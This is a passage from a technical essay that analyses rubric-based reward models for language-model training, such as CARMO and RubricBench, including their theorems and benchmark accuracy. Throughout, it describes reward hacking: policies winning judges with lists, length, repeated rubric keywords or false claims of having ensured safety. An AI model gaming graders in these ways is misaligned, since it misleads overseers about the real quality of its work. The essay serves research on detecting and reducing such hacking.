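Gupta and colleagues warn that *CARMO* may generate a very large number of tokens, which raises costs and slows evaluation, but they give no figures.

The amount of computation needed for scoring depends largely on how the judge applies the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt, and their rubrics average 7.5 criteria. Scoring each criterion separately therefore takes about 120 judgments per prompt, compared with 16 when the judge gives each answer one score. Comparing answers in pairs also takes many judgments. Shen and colleagues use eight answers per prompt, which form 28 pairs, so four criteria require 112 requests to the judge, or 28 if it handles all the criteria for a pair at once. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

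In their experiments, the policy trained with separate requests averaged 63.0 points on four benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for the one trained with combined requests. The same model served as judge in training and on the benchmarks, which weakens this evidence.

Gupta and colleagues say that the generator may write different criteria on each run because it samples its text, so the same answer can receive different scores. They don't measure this variation, and their tests of judges removed most of it by having the models always choose the most probable next token.

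Gunjal and colleagues write each rubric once and reuse it throughout training. This saves the work of writing new criteria and keeps the standard constant. But if the rubric for the Napoleon prompt omits something important, the policy is trained on a score with the same omission every time the prompt comes up.

### The Napoleon prompt, scored

The scores in this example are invented. A policy writes two answers to the student's request for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. One is an outline with twelve bullets, each naming an area of influence. The other is an essay that discusses three areas in depth and gets one date wrong.

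For comparison, Gupta and colleagues used a standard judge prompt whose fixed criteria include relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail. Suppose a judge grades both answers on these four from 1 to 10. The outline gets 9, 9, 5 and 9, an average of 8.0. The essay gets 9, 8, 8 and 5, an average of 7.5. The essay scores three points higher on depth, but the judge counts the outline's twelve bullets as detail, so the outline wins overall.

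A generator then writes four criteria for this prompt:

| Criterion | Weight | Outline | Essay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explains how the Napoleonic Code shaped civil law outside France | 4 | No | Yes |
| Connects Napoleon's rule with the later unification of Germany or Italy | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Weighs Napoleon's influence against that of the French Revolution | 2 | No | Yes |
| Gets a date or event wrong | −2 | No | Yes |
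| **Score** | | **4/10 = 0.40** | **8/10 = 0.80** |

The outline earns the points for unification because one bullet makes the connection. It gets no points for the Napoleonic Code because it lists the Code without explaining its effects. The essay loses two points for the wrong date but still scores twice as high as the outline.

Now suppose the generator adds "covers at least six areas of influence" and marks it as essential, with a weight of 5. Only the outline meets this criterion, so its score rises to 9/15, or 0.60, while the essay's falls to 8/15, or 0.53. The outline has the advantage again, even though the new criterion is plausible, was written for this prompt and never mentions lists.

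With a weight of 3, the essay would still win, by 0.62 to 0.54. But the policy could earn those three points by appending a list of six areas to the essay, without improving the analysis.

### How criteria are meant to reduce hacking

Gupta and colleagues argue that generated criteria reduce reward hacking because they include only what matters and change from prompt to prompt. A trick that earns a high score on one prompt should then fail on another.

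The choice of criteria depends on the generator's judgment. For the prompt "Can you provide me with Technology's full legal history?", the generator wrote ten criteria, including detail and comprehensiveness. One answer explained why a full history wasn't possible and suggested narrower topics. The other was a numbered list that ran from the invention of writing to artificial intelligence. The judge chose the list, although it noted that the list lacked the dates, legal cases and references called for in the criteria. Many users might make the same choice. But criteria such as comprehensiveness can still reward length, even though the generator is instructed to ignore length. Shan and Shao warn that a policy can exploit "completeness" by writing long answers with little substance.

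Most generated criteria are also presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something. The hamster rubric has criteria for legal rules, sympathy, safety advice and practical options, and each encourages the policy to write more. Absence criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, are less common. Pitfalls make up only 13% of the medical criteria and 14.5% of the scientific ones in the datasets from Gunjal and colleagues. Some pitfalls also encourage padding, because the generator's instructions require each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and an answer avoids a "Does not mention" penalty by mentioning the item.

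Leaving irrelevant qualities out of the criteria works only if the judge ignores them too, which is easier when a criterion is narrow and factual, such as whether the response gives a dose of 150 milliequivalents.

A rubric can also omit something that matters. The rubric for the Napoleon prompt has no criterion for whether the argument holds together, so three unconnected paragraphs could earn full marks. Under explicit aggregation, the policy's score would not fall if its essays became less coherent.

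Changing the criteria for each prompt helps less if the generator keeps writing similar ones. Gupta and colleagues publish the full criteria for six prompts, and five of the six rubrics include both accuracy and clarity. The clarity criterion for the hamster prompt includes "step-by-step instructions if necessary". If the judge tends to rate numbered steps as clear, the policy can earn points for them on many prompts.

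Some tricks work on the judge regardless of the criterion. Shan and Shao give the example of a policy that repeats a rubric's keywords, for instance by claiming to have ensured safety without doing the work. If the judge accepts such claims, the policy can make them about any requirement it can predict from the prompt, so writing new criteria for each prompt won't stop it.

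## The mathematical argument for prompt-specific criteria

Gupta and colleagues support *CARMO* with two theorems. The first compares a reward model that uses only relevant criteria with one that also uses surface features. The second concerns the limits of any fixed set of criteria.

Both treat a criterion as a function $c(x, y)$ that gives a number for each prompt $x$ and answer $y$. True quality, $R(x, y)$, is another such function. A reward model is a weighted sum of $n$ criteria plus a constant:

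$$\hat{R}(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, c_i(x, y) + \beta$$

The theorems measure a model's accuracy by its mean squared error, $E[(R - \hat{R})^2]$, over a fixed distribution of prompts and answers. Guessing the average quality every time gives an error equal to the variance of $R$, so a useful model has to do better.

### Relevant and spurious criteria

A criterion $c$ is relevant if its covariance with quality $R$ has at least a fixed magnitude, $|\mathrm{Cov}(c, R)| \geq \delta$, and a criterion $s$ is spurious if its covariance with quality is close to zero, $|\mathrm{Cov}(s, R)| \leq \epsilon$. Gupta and colleagues also assume that quality and all the criteria vary, that spurious criteria are uncorrelated with relevant ones, and that spurious criteria can't predict quality even when combined.

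Theorem 1 compares two models with $n$ criteria each. All of the first model's criteria are relevant, while $k$ of the second model's are spurious. If both models use the weights that minimise their error, the first has the lower error.

The calculation is simple when quality and the criteria all have mean 0 and variance 1 and the criteria are uncorrelated with each other. The best weight for each criterion is then its covariance with quality, and the error is

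$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}(c_i, R)^2$$

Four criteria, each with a covariance of 0.4, leave an error of $1 - 4(0.16) = 0.36$. Replacing two of them with criteria whose covariance is 0.02 raises the error to $1 - 2(0.16) - 2(0.0004)$, or about 0.68.

The spurious criteria do not increase the error here. The two relevant criteria alone would leave an error of 0.68, and adding the spurious ones lowers it very slightly. The second model is worse only because it has two fewer useful criteria. Theorem 1 is therefore an argument about limited space. If a rubric has room for four criteria, one about lists takes the place of one about analysis.

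Even this argument needs stronger assumptions than the paper gives. Suppose the first model's four criteria are all relevant, but each has a covariance of only 0.1 with quality. Its error is 0.96, which is worse than the 0.68 of the model with two good criteria and two useless ones. The error is also high, at about 0.83, if the four criteria each have a covariance of 0.4 with quality but a correlation of 0.9 with one another, because they mostly repeat the same information. The proof sets no conditions on the overlap among the relevant criteria, or on their strength compared with the other model's criteria. The conclusion holds if the two models share their useful criteria and the first replaces each spurious one with something that adds information.

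A lower error also doesn't guarantee a better ranking of answers to the same prompt. For example, a criterion might depend only on whether the prompt is easy. Answers to easy prompts are usually better, so the criterion counts as relevant and reduces the error. But it gives every answer to a prompt the same score, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

The largest gap in the argument is that Theorem 1 assumes the generated criteria are relevant. Gupta and colleagues label the first model "CARMO", but they do not prove that a language model will write relevant criteria when asked. Whether it does is the main question about the method.

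### When the prompts change

Gupta and colleagues motivate the theorem with a different problem, in which a feature that predicted quality in the training data stops predicting it on new prompts. A spurious criterion can then do serious harm.

Suppose "uses lists" has a covariance of 0.3 with quality in the training data, so the model gives it a weight of 0.3. The model then scores essays, where lists have no relation to quality. With the same scaling as before, a weight $a$ on a criterion $s$ changes the error by

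$$a^2 - 2a\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, R)$$

On the training data this is $0.09 - 0.18 = -0.09$, so the weight reduces the error. On the essays the second term is zero, so the weight adds 0.09 to the error. If lists make essays worse, with a covariance of −0.3, the weight adds 0.27.

This is a good reason to avoid one shared weight on lists, but Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. In the proof, both models' weights minimise error on the same distribution used to evaluate them. If the model were refit on essays, its weight on lists would fall to zero and the extra error would disappear.

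Prompt-specific criteria help with this problem only if the generator notices that the new prompt calls for something different.

### A reward that no fixed rubric predicts

Theorem 2 starts from any finite set of criteria. Gupta and colleagues prove that there is always some true reward $R$ for which the best weighted sum of those criteria does no better than a constant:

$$\min_{\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n,\, \beta} E\left[\Big(R - \sum_i \alpha_i c_i - \beta\Big)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

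The proof first subtracts each criterion's average so that all the criteria have mean zero. It then treats them as vectors, with two vectors at right angles when their covariance is zero. A set of $n$ criteria spans at most $n$ dimensions. The space of all possible rewards has more dimensions than that if there are at least two more possible prompt–answer pairs than criteria, which is always true in practice. The space therefore contains a reward at right angles to every criterion, and no weighted sum of the criteria can predict that reward.

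A world with four equally common cases shows how this works. Readers want lists in answers to how-to questions and continuous prose in essays:

| Prompt | Answer | "Uses a list" | Quality |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| How-to question | List | +1 | +1 |
| How-to question | Prose | −1 | −1 |
| Essay | List | +1 | −1 |
| Essay | Prose | −1 | +1 |

Lists help in how-to answers exactly as much as they hurt in essays, so the covariance between the last two columns is zero. The best weight for "uses a list" is therefore zero, and the criterion predicts nothing.

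A better criterion for this world would be "the format suits the prompt", which equals quality in all four cases. Theorem 2 applies to that criterion too. If readers liked lists everywhere, quality would match the "uses a list" column, and "the format suits the prompt" would not predict quality at all.

### Whether generated criteria escape the theorem

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model has to adapt its criteria, but the theorem still applies to criteria that already adapt to the prompt, such as "the format suits the prompt" or criteria from a generator.

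Suppose the generator always writes the same four criteria, in the same order, for a given prompt. The wording of each criterion changes from prompt to prompt, but the score on the first, second, third or fourth criterion is still a fixed function of the prompt and the answer. The whole procedure therefore amounts to four functions $c_1, \ldots, c_4$. Each counts as a criterion in the paper's Appendix C proof, which defines a criterion as any function from prompt–answer pairs to numbers. Gupta and colleagues invite readers to think of static qualities such as grammar or conciseness, but no step of the proof relies on that interpretation.

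The result still holds under small changes to the procedure. If the number of criteria varies up to some maximum, the missing ones can count as zeros. If the generator samples different criteria on each run, each function can be replaced by its average over runs, and a reward that is uncorrelated with the averages is also uncorrelated with the sampled scores. If the weights change with the prompt, the final score is still a single function of prompt and answer, so the theorem applies with $n = 1$. It also applies to any trained reward model with fixed parameters, so it gives no reason to prefer generated criteria to anything else.

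The paper's claim that adaptive criteria avoid the problem is only a conjecture, with an informal proof sketch. In the sketch, the system keeps generating criteria until some of them correlate with the new reward. Detecting that correlation would require information about the new reward, such as human ratings. *CARMO*'s generator receives no such ratings, so if two groups of users send the same prompts but want different things, both get the same criteria.

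A prompt often reveals what its writer wants, and a capable generator may use that information well. This is a plausible argument for the method, but it depends on what language models know about people's needs, which Theorem 2 doesn't address. The theorem also gives no reason to think the reward it constructs resembles what any real user wants, so a fixed rubric might still work well in practice.

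Gupta and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the theorems offer insight into how methods with no criteria or fixed criteria can fail, but don't refute those methods' performance in complex real-world settings. This is much weaker than the "Theoretical Guarantees Against Reward Hacking" they promise in their list of contributions.

### Low error and a policy that searches

Both theorems measure error on a fixed distribution of answers, and neither includes a policy. Training a policy changes the distribution by making high-scoring answers more common.

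Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's answers uses a trick, and the rest are split evenly between quality 1 and quality 0. The trick answers have quality −1, but the judge gives them a score of 2 and scores every other answer correctly. Its mean squared error is $0.001 \times 3^2 = 0.009$, compared with about 0.25 for a constant guess, so this judge would be excellent by the theorems' measure.

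Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.97. With the same judge and 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer uses the trick, in which case an answer that uses it will score highest. Average quality then falls to −0.26.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case for training with a KL penalty. Good answers have quality 0 and the judge scores them 0. Bad answers have quality −1, but the judge gives them a positive score. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta \times \text{score}}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If one answer in a thousand is bad before training and the judge scores it 1, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004, but bad answers make up 13% of the trained policy's output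 at $\beta = 5$ and 96% at $\beta = 10$.

They also prove a limit on the harm. The loss from training on a score $r$ instead of true quality $h$, after accounting for the KL penalty, is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \times C \times \mathrm{Var}(h - r)$$

The variance measures the judge's errors on a chosen set of answers. The coverage factor $C$ measures how well that set represents the answers that training might produce. It is the largest ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability in the set, where training may be on the score, true quality or any mixture of the two. In the example with $\beta = 10$, bad answers become more than 950 times as common, so if the set comes from the original policy, $C$ is at least 950 and a small average error on the set guarantees very little.

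Better ways of choosing answers can't always avoid the loss. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that select from a policy's answers without further training. They prove that, in the worst case, every such method loses at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C' \times \text{mean squared error}}$$

compared with a good policy, where $C'$ measures how much more common that policy's answers are than in the original policy's output. With an error of 0.01 and $C' = 100$, the loss is at least 0.25. A particular judge may do much better than this, but its average error alone can't show that it will.

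Two judges with the same mean squared error can also behave very differently. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The judge scores answers perfectly if they are more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds random error with variance 4 to the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and its mean squared error is about 2.7. As selection becomes stricter, almost all the chosen answers come from the middle range and score highly because of large positive errors, so their average quality never reaches 1. If the judge instead made independent, normally distributed errors of the same average size on all answers, average quality would rise without limit.

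A reward model's errors matter most on the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for training with a KL penalty, assuming that both scores and true quality are spread evenly from 0 to 1 before training. The trained policy's average quality is then a weighted average in which answers with score $u$ are weighted in proportion to $e^{\beta u}$. At $\beta = 10$, the top-scoring answers count about 22,000 times as much as the lowest-scoring ones, so a reward model can misrank most poor answers with little effect on what the policy learns. Mean squared error doesn't reflect this difference because it weights errors equally at every score.

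No practical rubric can remove the risk of reward hacking entirely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines a score as unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper shows that, across all stochastic policies, a score can be unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if the score or the true reward is constant. Prompt-specific criteria could still make harmful policy changes harder to find or less rewarding.

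### What has to be measured

Testing whether generated criteria are relevant requires comparing the scores they produce with independent judgments of answers to the same prompt, especially good answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the prompt alone. Their scores agreed with a reference judge on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so the chance level isn't 50%, and a rubric that both answers satisfy would lower the figure without favouring the worse answer. The reference judge was also GPT-4.1, which probably made agreement easier. Even so, the rubrics were less informative about the stronger model's answers, which are the kind that matter most in training.

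Coverage here means the share of an answer's important qualities that the criteria include. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model a policy that divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which affect its score. They prove that the policy puts less effort into the unscored aspects than an ideal policy would.

For example, suppose facts, analysis and coherence matter equally in an essay, quality in each grows with the square root of effort, and the rubric leaves out coherence. If the policy responds half to the rubric and half to true quality, coherence gets 11% of its effort, whereas an ideal policy would give it a third. This doesn't show that training makes essays worse. The result still applies to prompt-specific criteria, since they are finite too.

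Rubric coverage can be uneven as well as incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across rubrics for 500 prompts, presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%.

The criteria have to be tested by training a policy on them and tracking quality separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that good criteria can still create bad incentives, because adding up the scores rewards an easy criterion as much as a hard one of equal weight. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that even if a score correlates with quality before training, optimising it can leave the policy with a lower true reward than it had at the start. The test also has to run for long enough. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training score and the reference score rose together for about 240 steps, then the reference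 score fell while the training score kept rising.

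## Accuracy tests of judges given generated criteria

Researchers can test whether generated criteria track quality by giving a judge pairs of answers where they already know which is better. The judge reads the prompt and both answers and picks one. Researchers run the test once with an ordinary judge prompt and once with generated criteria, then compare how often the judge is right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test requires no policy and no training, so it takes little enough compute to repeat on many judges.

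### CARMO on RewardBench

Gupta and colleagues ran most of their tests on RewardBench, which divides its pairs into four categories. Chat covers everyday requests, Safety covers prompts that a model should or shouldn't refuse, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. Chat Hard matters most for reward hacking because four of its six subsets contain pairs designed to mislead a judge.

They compared *CARMO* with two simpler prompts. The plain prompt asks which answer follows the instruction better and forbids any explanation. The ordinary judge prompt has the judge explain its choice before giving a verdict. The judges were current in 2024, and their accuracy on Chat Hard was as follows:

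| Judge | Plain prompt | Ordinary judge prompt | *CARMO* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.8% | 65.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4 | 80.2% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9% | 67.7% | 69.2% |

The jump for GPT-4o-mini is probably a mistake. Each category score is the average of its subset scores, and GPT-4o-mini's six subset scores with *CARMO* average 69.0%, not 85.7%. The other eleven entries match their subset averages. At 69.0%, the gain over the ordinary prompt would be about 3.5 points instead of 20, and GPT-4o-mini would no longer beat GPT-4o.

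GPT-4o's two-point gain comes almost entirely from the hard questions from MT-Bench (a set of multi-turn conversations), where its accuracy rose from 89.2% to 100%. Those scores are consistent with a subset of 37 pairs, so the improvement amounts to four pairs. The criteria helped some weaker judges resist misleading answers, including GPT-4o-mini, whose average on the four adversarial subsets rose from 55.4% to 60.8%. On the same subsets, GPT-4o averaged 75.1% with either prompt, and GPT-4 fell from 73.7% to 69.7%.

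Llama's low score also depends on the MT-Bench questions. It got 83.8% of them right with the plain prompt but about half with either of the other prompts. On the other five subsets, *CARMO* scored slightly higher than the plain prompt.

In Safety and Reasoning the gains were small but more consistent. All four judges scored higher with *CARMO* than with the ordinary prompt, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Some subset scores fell even though the averages rose. Gupta and colleagues give subset scores for six judges, including Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-72B, and four of the six did worse on mathematics. On one set of safety prompts, all six got better at choosing a refusal when it was the right response, but three got worse at choosing a helpful answer when the prompt should have been answered. The generator is instructed to write criteria that keep answers harmless, which may have pushed the judges towards refusals.

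### What the comparison measures

The fixed criteria in the ordinary judge prompt include "depth" and "level of detail". Both give a judge reason to prefer longer answers, although the prompt also includes an instruction to ignore length. If *CARMO* does better, it may be because it drops these terms rather than because it adds criteria for each prompt. A fixed rubric without those two terms would have been a useful control.

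The ordinary prompt also lets the judge declare a tie, but *CARMO*'s prompt does not. If the researchers counted ties as errors, the ordinary prompt lost some points for that reason alone.

On three other benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues included a method called Prometheus, in which the judge grades an answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric that someone has to supply. Accuracy was as follows:

| Judge | Method | HHH Alignment | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
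|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 77.6% | 54.3% | 55.0% |
| | Prometheus | 79.2% | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| | *CARMO* | 81.1% | 53.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 88.4% | 56.4% | 63.3% |
| | Prometheus | 88.7% | 53.5% | 62.1% |
| | *CARMO* | 89.9% | 57.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 88.5% | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| | Prometheus | 91.4% | 55.2% | 62.7% |
| | *CARMO* | 93.3% | 57.7% | 64.6% |

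*CARMO* beat Prometheus in all nine comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.5 points. Prometheus may have been at a disadvantage because it grades in whole numbers, so two answers can easily get the same grade. *CARMO* beat the ordinary prompt in seven comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The largest gains were on HHH Alignment.

*CARMO* shows the advantage of two calls over one only in a chart, without exact numbers. It reports results the same way for a more detailed version of the method, in which the judge compares the answers on each criterion before giving its overall verdict. That version scored slightly higher with GPT-4o and used more tokens.

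None of these results shows whether criteria weaken a judge's preference for length or lists. The closest test is AlpacaEval Length, a RewardBench subset that Gupta and colleagues describe as a test on length-sensitive prompts. Three judges did better on it with *CARMO* than with the ordinary prompt, three did worse, and the average change was close to zero.

Even a clear rise in accuracy wouldn't show that generated criteria reduce a judge's bias towards length or format, because accuracy can rise while the judge picks the longer answer more often. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs and the shorter answer is better in the other 20. A judge that gets 68 of the 80 and 8 of the 20 right has an accuracy of 76% and picks the longer answer 80 times. If it then gets 76 and 4 right, its accuracy rises to 80%, but it picks the longer answer 92 times. A direct test would run the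 judge with and without generated criteria on edited pairs like those in *From Lists to Emojis*, where only the format differs.

### RubricBench

A harder test appeared in March 2026. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, selected 1,147 pairs from existing benchmarks, covering chat, instruction-following, science and mathematics, code, and safety. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

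- The prompt combined several requirements, some of which might be unstated. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for instance, should avoid jargon.
- The rejected answer looked better than it was, because it was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted, or more confident or professional in tone.
- Judge models made at least two different kinds of reasoning error when they evaluated the pair.

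Experts then wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no criteria, most often four to six. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only the criteria they agreed on.

Seven language models judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they generated from the prompt, and with the experts' rubric:

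| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Generated rubrics improved every judge's accuracy, but five of the seven gained less than five points. Switching from generated to expert rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. The highest accuracy with a generated rubric, 60.4%, was 13 points below the lowest with an expert one.

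Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance, partly because Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs that mislead judges. DeepSeek scored 11 points below chance, so some of its 19-point gain with a rubric may come from losing a bias towards wrong answers, not from getting much better at recognising right ones. That would still be an improvement for a reward model. Most of DeepSeek's gain came from chat and instruction-following, and its accuracy on science and mathematics barely changed.

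Differences between the prompts may also explain part of the gain. The prompt for judging with a rubric includes an instruction to ignore length and formatting unless a criterion mentions them, whereas the prompt without a rubric mentions only length. The comparison between generated and expert rubrics doesn't have this problem, because the judge gets the same instructions in both cases.

These results test the claim about reward hacking more directly than *CARMO*'s do, because *RubricBench* deliberately includes rejected answers that are longer or better formatted. But a pair could also be included for one of the other two reasons, and Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for pairs with misleading length or format. So we can't tell how much of any gain comes from a weaker preference for those features.

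### What generated rubrics get wrong

The main problem seems to be the content of the generated rubrics, because people do badly with them too. Zhang and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs. They chose the right answer 92% of the time with the expert rubrics and 61% with rubrics generated by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy on the same pairs was 83% with the expert rubrics and 54% with the generated ones.

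One of the prompts reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The expert rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing information. The generated rubric checks whether the calculation is correct, so it favours an answer that assumes a rate of 3% over one that asks which rate applies. Another prompt asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL database query for use with MongoDB, a different kind of database. The experts wanted the answer to say that this wasn't realistic and to cover a defined subset of queries. The generated rubric instead required complete coverage, as well as particular software libraries that the user hadn't asked for.

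In both cases the generator took the prompt at face value and wrote criteria for a complete answer. This is a serious weakness in a defence against reward hacking, because a policy trained on such criteria would learn to make up an interest rate or claim to handle every case. It also affects safety. Given a request for explicit content about a real person, the generator wrote criteria that checked for the requested details, so a refusal would fail. On the safety pairs, methods with generated rubrics were right only 25% to 39% of the time, compared with about 90% or more with expert rubrics.

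Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to match generated criteria to the experts'. Five methods of prompting a model for criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the expert criteria. The method that recovered the most started from high-level criteria that people had chosen. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the experts'. *RubricBench* calls this the "hallucination rate". That name is too harsh, because a short expert list can leave out sensible criteria. The matching was also strict, and its results agreed with human annotations on only 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

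A separate rating gave a similar result. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was for its prompt, and put 17.9% of the generated criteria in the lowest category, compared with 10.1% of the experts' criteria. It also rated more of the generated criteria as extremely rigid, meaning they require an exact format or wording.

Generating more criteria didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics made almost no difference. With two randomly chosen expert criteria, however, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%. It seems that the generators often miss the few requirements that decide which answer is better, and that longer lists mostly add requirements that don't affect that choice.

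All five methods relied on prompting, so the gap may be smaller for models trained to write criteria.

### Errors in applying good criteria

With expert rubrics, most judges reach about 83% to 85% accuracy, below the 92% that people reached on the sample. Some of the remaining errors are relevant to Gupta and colleagues' argument that written criteria restrict a judge to the features those criteria list.

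In one pair, both answers to a question about hydration met every criterion. The judge broke the tie by choosing the answer that fitted better with healthy drinking habits, which the rubric didn't mention. In another pair, the rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Zhang and colleagues say the judge treated a binding requirement as something it could trade against other qualities. Using a formula to combine the verdicts on each criterion would prevent this if the requirement had enough weight.

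A formula also needs accurate verdicts on the individual criteria. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Structure to Validity* by taking answers that met every criterion in an expert rubric and editing each one to break exactly one criterion. The judge had to identify the broken criterion without flagging any others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 26.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 33.9%. Telling the judge which broader quality each criterion belonged to raised these figures by only three to four percentage points.

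This measure is strict because one false alarm anywhere in the rubric counts as a failure, so accuracy on each criterion must be much higher than these figures. But false alarms also matter in training, where a small difference in score can determine a GRPO update.

### A second test on newer benchmarks

Qian and colleagues also compared a judge working without criteria to the same judge using criteria written from the prompt alone, which is the basic design of *CARMO*:

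| Test set | No criteria | Criteria from the prompt | Refined criteria |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| RM-Bench, Chat | 61.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 87.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 58.1% | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise IF | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 79.8% | 80.3% | 85.6% |

Criteria written from the prompt alone raised accuracy on three sets and lowered it on three. The drop on RM-Bench is too small to be meaningful, since the scores are consistent with a set of 129 pairs, where the difference would be one pair. The losses of nearly five points on JudgeBench and RewardBench's Chat category are harder to dismiss. On Chat, the judge was already right 87% of the time, and a mediocre rubric may have caused it to miss differences it would otherwise have detected. The six-point gain on Chat Hard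 is larger than the one *CARMO* reports for GPT-4o.

The last column shows the researchers' own method, which breaks the idea of a good answer down into increasingly specific criteria, discards those that don't fit the prompt, and tries the rest on six sample answers of varying quality before choosing among them. Judging with the chosen criteria beat judging without criteria on all six sets, by 1 to 10 points, so more carefully generated criteria can help consistently.

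Trying criteria on sample answers isn't enough by itself. When Qian and colleagues chose revised criteria only for how well they separated the sample answers and how consistently two judges scored them, 17.8% of the chosen criteria weren't valid requirements for the prompt. In that experiment, which used 750 pairs from RubricBench and two older judges, accuracy averaged 48.1% with ordinary generated criteria. Checking validity before trying the criteria on sample answers raised it to 49.9%, still no better than guessing.

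### From accuracy to training

The answers in these benchmarks come from models that never trained against the judge under test. Some of the rejected answers in *RubricBench* are misleading, but nobody optimised them to satisfy a generated rubric. A policy in training can try thousands of answers against the judge and learn which ones score well.

In the earlier example, one answer in a thousand used a trick that fooled an otherwise accurate judge. At that rate, about two of the 2,294 answers in *RubricBench* would use the trick. Even if both caused a wrong verdict, the judge's accuracy would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points, but training could make the trick common.

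Benchmark accuracy can also understate how well a judge would work in training. Many benchmark pairs compare answers from different models, which can differ in style as well as quality. In GRPO, the judge compares answers from the same policy, so a judge that handles differences between models badly might still rank those answers well. For example, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (2025), a checklist-based judge scored lower on RewardBench than some trained reward models but produced better policies.

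## Reward models trained to write or use criteria

A generator that is only prompted gets no feedback on whether its criteria helped a judge pick the better answer. It can write criteria that suit almost any question, such as accuracy and clarity, and miss the requirement that separates the better answer from the worse one. *RubricBench* found this problem in many generated rubrics. Training can supply this feedback, usually from preference pairs, where a criterion counts as good if it leads the judge to the preferred answer.

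In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from the company DeepSeek, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested how much this feedback could help. Four times for each test item, GPT-4o wrote criteria (called "principles" in the paper) and scored the answers. The researchers kept the criteria that had led to the right choice and gave them to two judges. The test sets were Chat Hard from RewardBench and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions.

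| Judge | Test set | No criteria | Its own criteria | Selected criteria |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Chat Hard | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | IFEval | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Chat Hard | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | IFEval | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

GPT-4o scored slightly lower with its own criteria than with none. The selected criteria raised its score by less than two points, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to select them. Gemma gained more on Chat Hard, but part of that gain may come from using a stronger model's criteria.

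### Selecting criteria that agree with the labels

In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1-mini receives a prompt and its answers, ranked from best to worst, and identifies what makes the better ones better. It then writes two kinds of criteria. "Hard rules" restate explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a one-paragraph limit. "Principles" describe general qualities that distinguish better answers from worse ones.

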